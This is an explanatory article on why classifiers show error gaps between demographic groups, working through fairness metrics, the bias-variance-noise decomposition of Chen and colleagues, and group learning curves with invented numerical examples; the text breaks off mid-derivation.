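# Why a classifier can be discriminatory: bias, variance, noise and the size of the training set

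## What does this account mean by a discriminatory classifier?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, hospitals to predict which patients are likely to die, and some American courts to predict which defendants will offend again. Every classifier makes mistakes, and it often makes more of them on one demographic group than on another. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) called this difference discrimination. They argued that much of it arises because the data contain too few examples from a group or too little information about each person. Collecting more data can then reduce the difference without making the predictions less accurate.

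### Learning from labelled examples

A developer uses an algorithm to learn such a rule from a training set, a collection of records of people whose outcomes are already known. Each record holds some features (age, education, occupation) and a label, the outcome the classifier should learn to predict. In the Adult dataset, a widely used extract of 32,561 US census records, the label states whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who did are the positives and the rest are the negatives. "Positive" does not mean that the outcome is good. In a dataset about crime, the positives are the people who reoffended.

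A learning algorithm then searches for a rule whose predictions fit the labels. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights until high scores go mostly to positives and low scores mostly to negatives. The rule predicts positive when the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5. The developer then tests the rule on people outside the training set, because a rule can fit its training data closely and still predict poorly for new people.

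A classifier's errors can differ by group even when group membership is not one of its features. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) points out that COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for defendants, does not take race as an explicit input. Its errors still differ by race. Deleting the sensitive column seldom helps much, because many features correlate slightly with sex or ethnicity. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) explains how a handful of these weak correlations can together predict someone's group well.

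### Groups, errors and gaps

A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, by which fairness is judged. Its base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. Base rates can differ widely between groups. In the Adult data, 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned more than $50,000.

The simplest measure of error is the zero-one loss, the share of predictions that are wrong. It treats all mistakes alike, but in most applications the two possible mistakes hurt different people. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier predicts to be negative. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom it predicts to be positive. When the prediction is a number, such as the one-to-five rating in a book review, the usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the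 average over the group of the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. An error of two stars adds 4 to the total before averaging, while an error of half a star adds 0.25.

Choose one of these measures and write E_A and E_B for its value in groups A and B. The group gap is then

|E_A − E_B|,

the absolute difference between the two. Chen and colleagues call this quantity the discrimination level. A classifier with a gap of zero in both the false negative and the false positive rate satisfies equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, for cases where the positive outcome is the desirable one. It asks only that people who would, say, repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

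The choice of measure matters a great deal. In an invented example, a classifier makes predictions for 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | |
| True positives | 200 | 20 | |
| – of whom missed | 60 | 10 | |
| True negatives | 600 | 180 | |
| – of whom wrongly flagged | 60 | 9 | |
| Base rate | 0.25 | 0.10 | |
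| Zero-one loss | 0.15 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

By overall error, group A is worse off: the classifier is wrong about 15% of its members and about 9.5% of group B. By the false negative rate group B is worse off, and by a wide margin, since the classifier misses half of its true positives. The base rate reconciles the two. In any group,

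zero-one loss = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

One in ten members of group B is positive, so a false negative rate of 0.50 adds only 0.05 to the group's overall error. A classifier that predicted "negative" for everyone in group B would miss every positive, but its zero-one loss on the group would be only 0.10.

Which group is disadvantaged depends on what the prediction is used for. If a positive prediction brings a loan, false negatives harm applicants, so group B is disadvantaged. If it brings detention before trial, false positives harm defendants, so group A is disadvantaged. Closing some of the gaps can still leave others. If group B had the same false negative and false positive rates as group A, 0.30 and 0.10, its overall error (zero-one loss) would still differ, at 0.12 against 0.15 for group A.

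Real systems show the same disagreement. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), different fairness measures gave conflicting results for the same model and data, and the results also changed with the decision threshold and with how the experimenters defined the groups. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's score for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second when the two groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in these data (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants).

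A score is calibrated if people in each group turn out positive at the rate the score indicates, so that about three in ten of those who receive a score of 0.3 are positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score calibrated in both groups cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who turn out positive, and the same average in both among those who turn out negative, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Chouldechova proved the counterpart for yes-or-no predictions. However, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that the conflict arises when the same output must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. Applying a threshold to a calibrated score can sometimes still yield decisions with equal error rates.

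Chen and colleagues accept that anyone who uses their method still has to decide which measure should be equal across groups, and how much to give up to make it equal.

### Why average over training sets

The table describes one trained model. If the developer had collected a different thousand records from the same population, the algorithm would have produced a somewhat different rule with a different gap.

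Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regression models on different random subsamples of the COMPAS data and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 models agreed on the first person, but they split so evenly on the second that picking one model to use would have amounted to tossing a coin. They then repeated this with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For about half of the people in the test data, two models drawn at random agreed less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, agreement was close to the minimum possible.

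Chen and colleagues address this by defining the gap over all the training sets that a developer might have drawn. Let e_A(D) be the error in group A of the model trained on training set D, and let E_A now be the average of e_A(D) over random training sets of the same size. The expected gap is |E_A − E_B|, where E_B is defined in the same way.

The averaging comes before the absolute value, so differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half of all training sets produce a model that is worse for group A by 0.04, and the other half produce a model that is worse for group B by 0.04. Every model then has a gap of 0.04, but the expected gap is zero. The expected gap measures the disadvantage that a training method consistently causes for one group, and excludes the part due to chance. This makes it useful for studying causes, but less reassuring to a patient, who is affected only by the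 one model the hospital installed.

A developer normally has only one dataset and cannot draw new ones, so the usual substitute is the bootstrap. The developer samples records from the dataset at random, with replacement, to make an imitation training set, then trains a model on it. They repeat this many times and average the results. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of resampling when the training set is small.

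A single training run is most misleading for small groups. Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that measures of group fairness vary widely between training runs of the same neural network, and traced the variation to unstable learning on under-represented groups. In speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one model six times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which governs such things as the order of the training examples. Among Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the word error rate spanned 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. On held-out recordings of the kind the model had trained on, it spanned only 0.04 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The spread shrank but did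 not disappear when the team roughly doubled the training audio and made it more diverse. These runs differed in their seeds, not their training sets, so they do not measure the variation that the expected gap averages out, but they give the same reason to distrust a gap from one run.

A second source of uncertainty, easily confused with the first, is that a group's error rate is estimated from a limited number of test cases. In the table, group B's false negative rate of 0.50 is based on only 20 people. By the usual formula, the gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.43 (with so few people, even that is approximate). The most striking number in the table could therefore be due to chance in who was in the test set. Adding test cases reduces this uncertainty but not the first kind. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test set of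 accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from test sampling fell ninefold, while the spread between seeds hardly changed.

### The question in 2018

Research on fair classification was growing quickly when the paper appeared. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counted 20 publications on methods for reducing bias in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Of the 341 publications they collected, 212 covered methods that change the training procedure, 123 covered methods that change the training data, and 56 covered methods that adjust a finished model. Some were counted in more than one group. The methods that change the training data, known as pre-processing, alter the data a developer already has, for example by switching the labels of selected records, and do not involve collecting more.

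Most of these methods impose a fairness constraint, a rule that forces some measure to be equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues impose it after training, by giving each group its own threshold and, where necessary, randomizing some decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied how such constraints affect public safety when courts decide whom to detain before trial. They proved that, without a constraint, the rule that best protects public safety applies a single risk threshold to everyone. Under several common definitions of fairness, the best rule that satisfies the constraint sets different thresholds by race; it might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. Because the two rules generally differ, the constraint reduces public safety, and in data from Broward County, Florida, they found that the reduction could be large.

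Chen and colleagues objected to giving up accuracy for fairness where a wrong prediction can be fatal. They considered it unethical to randomize predictions in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. In the invented table, one way to close the gap in false negative rates is to raise group A's rate from 0.30 to 0.50. The classifier would then miss 40 more people in group A, and nobody in group B would be better off. A gentler option is to lower the threshold for group B, which would find more of its positives but also wrongly flag more of its negatives. Neither option makes the underlying score more accurate.

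In the 2018 paper, the authors start by questioning that assumption. How accurate a score can be for group B depends on how many members of group B were in the training set and what the developer recorded about them, and the authors thought these factors had received comparatively little attention. "Algorithms are only as good as the data they're using," Chen said in *Making ML systems less biased*, an article from the authors' laboratory, MIT CSAIL. The authors therefore proposed to diagnose a gap before constraining anything, by splitting it into differences in bias, variance and noise.

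Chen and colleagues make two assumptions that limit their diagnosis. The first is that the labels are right. They exclude historical bias in labels and problems with where the data came from, so an error always means a disagreement with the recorded outcome. The second is that observed differences in error are discriminatory, though they grant that people may not regard them that way in some domains. *Classification* records objections to both. Under these assumptions, a classifier is discriminatory, for a chosen measure of error and a chosen pair of groups, to the extent that its expected gap is greater than zero. Calling it discriminatory implies nothing about anyone's intentions or about the law.

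## How does an error gap between groups split into bias, variance and noise?

A classifier can be wrong about a person because of noise, bias or variance. Noise means that the recorded features leave the outcome uncertain, so even the best possible prediction sometimes fails. Bias means that the learning method gets people like this one wrong whatever training set it receives. Variance means that the developer happened to draw a training set that produced an unusual model. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, worked out how much each contributes to the error for a single combination of features, and Chen and colleagues extended the result to the gap between two groups.

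### Errors at a single point

Statisticians call a combination of recorded features a point. For example, all 40-year-old married accountants who work 45 hours a week are at the same point. Outcomes vary at a point, since some of these accountants earn more than $50,000 and others do not. Predictions also vary, because models trained on different training sets disagree.

A loss function measures how bad it is to predict one value when the true value is another. Squared loss is the squared difference between the two values, and zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

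Domingos builds the definitions from two reference predictions. The optimal prediction has the lowest expected loss given the features. Training a model on every possible training set of a given size would produce a collection of predictions at a given point, and the main prediction is the value with the lowest average loss against that collection. For zero-one loss, it is the majority vote, so if 60% of the models predict positive, the main prediction is positive. For squared loss, it is the mean, so if half the models predict one star and half predict two, the main prediction is 1.5 stars, even though no model predicted that value.

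The three parts then have exact meanings:

- Noise is the expected loss of the optimal prediction against the actual outcomes.
- Bias is the loss of the main prediction against the optimal prediction.
- Variance is the average loss of the individual models' predictions against the main prediction.

Variance measures how much a method's predictions change with the training data, regardless of whether they are right. A method that ignored its training data and always predicted "negative" would have no variance, though it might have a lot of bias. Noise depends on the features but not on the learning method. Chen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the effect of unrecorded variables. For example, recording an accountant's employer and seniority would reduce the noise by making their income easier to predict.

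### Squared loss: the parts add up

Write t for the outcome, y for the prediction of a model trained on a random training set, y_opt for the optimal prediction and y_main for the main prediction. Then

t − y = (t − y_opt) + (y_opt − y_main) + (y_main − y).

Square both sides and average over outcomes and training sets. The squares of the three brackets become noise, bias and variance. The products of different brackets average to zero, for two reasons. Under squared loss y_opt is the mean outcome and y_main is the mean prediction, so the deviations from each average to zero. And a new person's outcome is independent of the training set. This leaves

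expected squared error = noise + bias + variance.

Suppose that book reviews with a certain wording have an average rating of 4.0 stars and a variance of 0.50, and that the models predict 3.7 stars on average, with a variance of 0.10. The expected squared error is 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.69. (Many textbooks call the middle term "squared bias". Domingos calls it simply bias, so that the same definition works for every loss.)

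### Zero-one loss: the parts need coefficients

Yes-or-no predictions do not add up so neatly. Let N be the noise at a point and p the share of models that agree with the optimal prediction there. A model that agrees is wrong with probability N. A model that disagrees predicts the other class, so it is wrong exactly when the optimal prediction is right, which happens with probability 1 − N. Together,

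expected error = p × N + (1 − p) × (1 − N) = (2p − 1) × N + (1 − p).

The last term, 1 − p, is the share of models that disagree with the optimal prediction. Its meaning depends on the majority. If most models make the optimal prediction, bias is 0 and the dissenters are the ones who depart from it, so 1 − p is the variance. If most models do not, bias is 1. The dissenters are now the models that make the optimal prediction, so the variance is p, and 1 − p equals bias minus variance. Both cases fit a single formula:

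expected error = c1 × noise + bias + c2 × variance,

where c1 = 2p − 1, and c2 is +1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 otherwise.

This is Domingos's result for two classes. Earlier researchers had tried to define bias and variance for zero-one loss so that they added up without coefficients, but Domingos objected that these definitions behaved oddly. Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, for example, gave the optimal classifier a non-zero bias. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, has since proved that only one family of loss functions, the g-Bregman divergences, splits cleanly into bias and variance. That family includes squared loss but not zero-one loss, so none of the earlier attempts could have succeeded.

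With more than two classes, the coefficients change again because a model can disagree with a wrong majority prediction and still be wrong. A smaller share of the variance therefore reduces error.

### From points to groups

A group's expected error is the average of the expected errors of its members. Averaging c1 × noise over the members of a group gives the group's noise term. Averaging the bias gives its bias term, and averaging c2 × variance gives its variance term. The three terms add up to the group's expected error. Subtracting group B's terms from group A's gives the theorem that Chen and colleagues published in 2018:

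expected gap = |Δnoise + Δbias + Δvariance|,

where each Δ is group A's term minus group B's. The proof needs only one step beyond Domingos, which is to change the order of averaging. Instead of taking each training set and averaging over people, take each person, average over training sets and outcomes using the formula above, and then average over the people in the group.

Cooper and colleagues argue that many of the 2018 paper's theoretical results follow directly from Domingos's definitions, and that its experiments do not use them. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the theorem adds a way to sort explanations. Anyone explaining an error gap has to attribute it to a difference in bias, variance or noise, or some combination of these, and each calls for different action.

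The differences can also offset each other. If group A has more noise and group B more bias, the gap may be close to zero even though A's noise and B's bias are both large.

For zero-one loss, the coefficients c1 and c2 differ from point to point, so they have to stay inside the averages. A developer cannot multiply a group's average noise by one number and its average variance by another. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, keep the coefficients inside when they apply the same decomposition to image classifiers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which splits the errors of AI models into bias and variance, describes the varying coefficients as the major drawback of the zero-one version, so it does not calculate its summary measure of incoherence for this loss.

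The theorem also covers false negative and false positive rates. The decomposition of a false negative rate averages only over people in the group whose actual outcome is positive. Since that outcome is fixed, the noise for each person is 1 if the optimal prediction from their features is negative and 0 if it is positive. The rest of the formula stays the same. A false positive rate decomposes in the same way, using people whose actual outcome is negative.

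The theorem as printed averages the noise over the actual positives, but the bias and variance over the whole group. This is a slip, because all three averages have to be over the actual positives. In an invented example, half of a group has features that make a positive outcome 90% likely, and the other half has features that make it 10% likely. One model in five predicts negative for the first half, and every model predicts negative for the second. The first half contains nine in ten of the group's actual positives, so the false negative rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, of which 0.18 is variance and 0.10 is noise. Averaging the variance over the whole group would give 0.10, and the parts would add up to 0.20 instead of 0.28.

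In this version the optimal prediction is still the one that makes the fewest errors in total, counting false positives and false negatives together. It does not make the fewest false negatives, since a classifier that predicted "positive" for everyone would make none. So although noise is a lower limit on the overall error, the noise in a false negative rate is not a lower limit on that rate.

### A worked example

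Suppose a person in group A and a person in group B have the same recorded features apart from group membership, and each has a positive outcome with probability 0.8. The optimal prediction for both is therefore positive, and the noise is 0.2. The models use group membership as a feature, and 90% of them predict positive for the person in group A, but only 40% do for the person in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
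|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive outcome | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Share of models predicting positive | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Main prediction | positive | negative | |
| c1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | |
| c2 | +1 | −1 | |
| Noise term | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Bias term | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Variance term | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Expected error | 0.26 | 0.56 | −0.30 |

Direct counting gives the same totals. For the person in group A, 90% of the models are wrong with probability 0.2 and 10% are wrong with probability 0.8, so the expected error is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. For the person in group B, it is 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56.

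The variance term for group B is negative because most of its models make the wrong prediction. The other 40% make the optimal prediction, so disagreement reduces the error. A common remedy for variance is to train many models and let them vote, which adopts the majority's prediction. In the example, voting would lower group A's error from 0.26 to 0.20 but raise group B's from 0.56 to 0.80, doubling the gap from 0.30 to 0.60.

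Voting usually does better than that. Domingos tested the decomposition on 30 datasets, assuming that they contained no noise. With decision trees, the helpful variance (where the main prediction was wrong) typically offset a large fraction of the harmful variance (where it was right). Boosting, which trains a series of models and combines their votes, reduced the harmful variance by 3.0 percentage points on average and the helpful variance by only 0.5. Those averages cover whole datasets, though, so voting could still increase errors for a group for which the main prediction is often wrong, even if it reduces them for everyone else.

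Noise is 0.2 for both people, so the difference of 0.20 between the noise terms in the table (0.16 and −0.04) does not mean that outcomes are harder to predict in group A. An unlikely outcome makes the optimal prediction wrong and the other prediction right. Most of group B's models make the other prediction, so uncertainty about the outcome slightly reduces their average error.

Cooper and colleagues also point out that when the vote is close, a small change in it can flip the main prediction. Suppose that the share of models predicting positive for the person in group B rises from 49% to 51%. The expected error falls only from 0.506 to 0.494, but the bias drops from 1 to 0 and the variance term rises from −0.49 to +0.49. If a group contains many people with close votes, small changes in the data can therefore shift much of its error between bias and variance. Cooper and colleagues measure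 how often two models agree, which doesn't require a main prediction but also doesn't split the error into bias, variance and noise.

James and Hastie proposed another way out in 1997, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) restates. They start from the error of the optimal prediction, which is the noise. The bias-effect is the change in expected error on moving from the optimal prediction to the main prediction. The variance-effect is the further change on moving from the main prediction to the individual models. These add up for any loss function, with no coefficients:

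| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bias-effect | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Variance-effect | 0.06 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
| Expected error | 0.26 | 0.56 | −0.30 |

In this decomposition, the variance-effect can still be negative, but when two groups have equal noise, the noise adds equally to their errors and the whole gap comes from the models' predictions. This decomposition seems better for explaining a gap in zero-one loss.

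### Does noise cancel when a developer compares two models?

Noise is hard to estimate, but Chen and colleagues remark that the noise terms cancel when a developer compares the error gaps of two models, because noise does not depend on the model. The developer could then work out how the models differ in bias without knowing the noise.

For squared loss, the noise cancels when a developer compares two models' error differences between groups, as long as the developer keeps track of which group is worse off. Suppose that in both models, noise adds 0.10 more to group A's error than to group B's. In the first model, bias and variance add 0.05 to this difference, making it 0.15. In the second, they subtract 0.30, making it −0.20. The two signed differences are 0.35 apart, all due to bias and variance. But the gaps, which ignore the sign, are 0.15 and 0.20. They are only 0.05 apart, because the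 noise has not cancelled.

For zero-one loss, the remark is wrong in general, even with the signs, because the noise term includes c1, which depends on how often the models agree with the optimal prediction. If a new learning method changes that share from p to p′, the noise term at the point changes by 2(p′ − p) × N. In the worked example, suppose the developer switches to a method for which 90% of the models predict positive for the person in group B. The expected error falls by 0.30, from 0.56 to 0.26. The bias falls by 1, the variance term rises by 0.50, and the noise term rises by 0.20. A developer who assumed the noise term had cancelled would calculate a fall in bias of 0.80 instead of 1.

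Under zero-one loss, the noise terms of two groups do not cancel, because they depend on the coefficient, according to the 2018 paper's appendix. The same is true when comparing two models. The error from assuming that noise cancels between models is small if there is little noise, or if both models agree with the optimal prediction about equally often. Under James and Hastie's split, noise cancels between models for every loss function, since it enters at full value whatever the model. The remaining difference between the models is the difference in their summed bias and variance effects.

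### Three scenarios

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three scenarios, in which the gap is due to variance, noise and bias respectively. In all three, neither the outcome nor the prediction depends on group membership once the features are known. Two people with the same features therefore have the same expected error, whichever groups they belong to, so an expected gap can arise only if the features are distributed differently in the two groups.

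In Chen and colleagues' variance scenario, the two groups have identical distributions, so the expected gap between their errors is zero, though the errors may differ by chance in a particular test sample. Chen and colleagues observe that bias and noise are equal in this scenario and attribute any perceived discrimination to variance. But the variance terms are also equal, because both groups have the same mix of points and the models vary equally at each point.

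Chen and colleagues list unequal sample sizes among the possible causes of a variance gap, but *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that unequal sizes alone don't create one when both groups share one predictor. If the features have the same covariance matrix in both groups, learning from a finite sample raises the expected error of both groups equally, whatever their sample sizes. If the features are distributed differently, the same imprecision in the shared predictor can raise one group's error more than the other's. For instance, a flexible model trained on hospital records will vary most in its predictions for kinds of patients who are rare in those records. A group with many such patients will have more error from variance, and more records of patients like them would help reduce it. Unequal sample sizes matter more directly if the model uses group membership, or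 if the developer trains a separate model for each group.

In the noise scenario, outcomes are harder to predict for some feature values than for others, and one group has more of its members at the harder values. Even the optimal classifier would then make more errors on that group. For example, the features might predict income well for salaried employees but badly for the self-employed, and group B might have more self-employed people.

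In the bias scenario, noise and variance are negligible, but the type of model suits one group better than the other. A straight line can follow a curve closely over a short stretch and miss it badly elsewhere. If most members of group A fall within that stretch and most members of group B fall outside it, group B will have the larger error. More records from the same population will not help, because every training set produces nearly the same line. A more flexible model can help if it removes more bias than it adds variance.

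A developer can test whether differences in features account for a gap by reweighting the people in each group so that both groups have the same mix of features. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), this makes the model's performance equal if the groups differ only in the distribution of their features and the model ignores group membership. The test does not show which part of the error is responsible, since reweighting would close the gap in both the noise scenario and the bias scenario. It also generally fails for models that use group membership, unless their predictions are optimal for each group.

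Zietlow and colleagues argue that the type of model determines whether bias, variance or noise contributes most to the gap. Simple models cannot fit even their training data well, so differences in noise and bias account for most of the gap. Large neural networks for images can fit almost any training set perfectly, so Zietlow and colleagues assume that these networks have close to zero bias and that the gap is roughly the difference in variance. If so, forcing the groups' errors to be equal on the training set achieves nothing, because both errors are already near zero there.

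The argument also requires noise to be zero. The justification is that most image datasets record a single label for each image, or keep only the most common one, so the data contain no disagreement between labels. Noise is then zero partly by definition. If another annotator might have labelled a blurred face differently, some uncertainty exists even though the dataset doesn't show it.

### What unequal noise implies

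Chen and colleagues draw two formal conclusions from the theorem. The first, Proposition 1, is that if the noise differs between the groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier.

The optimal classifier has no bias and no variance, so each group's error equals that group's average noise. If average noise differs between groups, their errors differ too. A model with no error gap must then differ from the optimal prediction at some points for at least some training sets, and every such difference counts as bias or variance.

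In the proposition, "noise" must mean the plain average, without the coefficient c1. The theorem's noise terms include c1, and in the worked example they are unequal, at 0.16 and −0.04, even though the optimal classifier would have an error of 0.20 for both people and therefore no gap. Applying the proposition to the theorem's terms would lead to the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the average noise is 0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B. The best possible classifier with these features has a gap of 0.10 in its overall error. Group B's error can't fall below 0.20 without new features, so closing the gap would require more mistakes about group A. A lower threshold for group B can narrow a gap in false negative rates without adding mistakes about group A, because it reduces group B's false negatives while increasing its false positives.

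The proposition does not imply that a model with no gap is good. A poor model might have an error of 0.25 in both groups. If improving it as far as possible lowered the errors to 0.10 and 0.20, both groups would be better off, but a gap of 0.10 would appear. The proposition also does not show that noise causes any particular gap, because the gap may come from bias or variance if the model is far from optimal.

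Chen and colleagues conclude that most methods for making classifiers fairer trade a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance. They consider this reasonable only when the model is already close to optimal and no one can measure further features. Proposition 1 does not quantify the accuracy lost in this trade. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) address this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* by estimating the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, given unlimited data and computing power, while keeping the gap within a chosen limit. They attribute that maximum to the data, and an actual classifier's shortfall from it to the developer's choices.

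### What constant noise implies

Proposition 2 concerns the opposite case, in which noise is the same at every point and in both groups. Under squared loss c1 is 1, so each group's noise term equals that constant and the two cancel in the gap. Any expected gap must then come from bias or variance, which a better model or more data can in principle reduce. Chen and colleagues add that randomizing predictions would be a poor remedy here, since it would make predictions worse to close a gap that the developer could have closed by improving them.

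They restrict the proposition to squared loss because of the coefficient c1. Part of it survives for zero-one loss, though. The formula for the expected error at a point rearranges to

expected error = N + (1 − 2N) × (1 − p).

If the noise N is the same everywhere, the gap between the groups is (1 − 2N) times the difference in how often their models disagree with the optimal prediction. Constant noise therefore shrinks any existing gap in overall error but cannot create one. In the worked example, the models disagree with the optimal prediction 10% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B. The gap would be 0.50 without noise, but noise of 0.2 reduces it to 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30.

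False negative rates behave differently, because constant noise can create a gap even for the optimal classifier. Suppose the noise is 0.2 everywhere, so that each person has a positive outcome with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. Half of group A has the higher probability, but only a tenth of group B does. The optimal classifier predicts positive for people with the higher probability and negative for everyone else, and its overall error is 0.20 in both groups. In group A, it misses 0.10 of the 0.50 who are positive, a false negative rate of 0.20. In group B, it misses 0.18 of the 0.26 who are positive, a rate of 0.69. The difference comes entirely from the share of each group that has the higher probability, which also gives the groups different base rates.

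Even for squared loss, Proposition 2 covers only noise in the outcome given the recorded features, not errors in recording the features. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) adds random errors of the same size to everyone's features and then fits a single line to two groups. The recording errors flatten the line, so its predictions lie too close to the overall average. Prediction errors are then larger for a group whose average is far from the overall one, and the difference between the groups grows as the recording errors increase. A hospital whose instruments were equally imprecise for every patient could therefore still end up with a model that was less accurate for one group.

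## How does the gap change as the training set grows?

More data usually reduces variance, because large training sets drawn from the same population resemble each other more than small ones do. It does not change the noise and may or may not reduce the bias. A developer therefore needs to know how fast each group's error falls, and at what level it stops falling, to tell whether more data would close a gap.

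### The group learning curve

A learning curve plots a method's expected error on new people against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues use a separate curve for each group and assume that, from some size onwards, it follows an inverse power law:

E_g = k_g × n_g^(−b_g) + f_g.

Here E_g is the expected error of group g, and n_g is the number of its members in the training set. The floor, f_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest is the excess error, which more data can remove. The scale, k_g, sets how large the excess is, and the exponent, b_g, sets how quickly it falls. Halving the excess takes twice the data if the exponent is 1, four times the data if it is 0.5, and 1,024 times the data if it is 0.1.

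The floor combines noise and bias, which need different remedies. With unlimited data, different training sets normally produce the same model, so no variance remains. Suppose the noise is 0.10 for everyone in a group, and this model differs from the optimal prediction for 5% of them. Under zero-one loss, the floor is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14, of which 0.10 is noise and 0.04 comes from bias that unlimited data did not remove. A group with noise of 0.14 and no bias would have the same floor. The first group needs a more flexible model and the second needs new features, but we can't distinguish the two cases from the learning curve alone. Chen and colleagues note that the bias disappears for consistent methods, which reach the optimal prediction given enough data.

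Developers often enlarge the whole training set while each group's share of it stays the same. If group g makes up a share s_g of n examples, then n_g = s_g × n, and the formula becomes

E_g = K_g × n^(−b_g) + f_g, where K_g = k_g × s_g^(−b_g).

A group with a smaller share of the training set has a larger effective scale K_g, but the same exponent and floor. The formula counts only the group's own examples, although a single model trained on everyone also learns about each group from the other groups' data. If the shares stay fixed, K_g can account for much of this effect, but a developer who plans to change the shares needs a curve with a separate term for other groups' data.

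### Three courses the gap can take

Subtracting one curve from the other gives

E_A − E_B = K_A × n^(−b_A) − K_B × n^(−b_B) + (f_A − f_B).

The first two terms shrink towards zero as n grows, so the gap approaches |f_A − f_B|, which is zero if the floors are equal. If they differ, the gap may fall steadily to its limit, or it may reach zero and then grow again with the other group worse off.

In the first invented example (example A), two groups have the same curve, with a scale of 1, an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of 0.10. The only difference is that one group supplies 10% of the training data and the other supplies 90%.

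| Training set | Minority error | Majority error | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Every tenfold increase in data divides the gap by about 3.2. Yet the minority's excess error is three times the majority's in every row but the last. With 1,000 examples it is 0.100 against 0.033, and with 10,000 it is 0.032 against 0.011. The ratio is (0.9 / 0.1)^0.5 = 3, which does not depend on n. The gap closes only because both groups' excess errors shrink toward zero in the same proportion.

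In example B, the training set contains n members of each group, and the curves are 4n^(−0.5) + 0.08 for group A and 2n^(−0.5) + 0.10 for group B. Group A is harder to learn about but has the lower floor.

| Examples per group | Group A error | Group B error | Group gap | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.180 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.206 | 0.163 | 0.043 | A |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 | neither |
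| 100,000 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.014 | B |
| Unlimited | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.020 | B |

A developer who stopped at 10,000 examples per group could report a gap of zero, because both groups would have an error of 0.12. Collecting more examples would bring the gap back, but it would also lower group A's error towards 0.08 and group B's towards 0.10. Stopping to keep the gap at zero would leave both groups with more errors than necessary.

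### Why two curves cross at most twice

When the exponents are equal, as in both examples, the curves can cross only once. Setting the difference to zero and solving for n gives

n = ((K_A − K_B) / (f_B − f_A))^(1/b),

which in example B is (2 / 0.02)² = 10,000. There is no crossing if one group has both the larger scale and the higher floor, since it is then worse off at every size.

When the exponents differ, the derivative settles the matter. The slope of the difference E_A − E_B is

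−b_A × K_A × n^(−b_A − 1) + b_B × K_B × n^(−b_B − 1).

The slope is zero when

n^(b_A − b_B) = (b_A × K_A) / (b_B × K_B),

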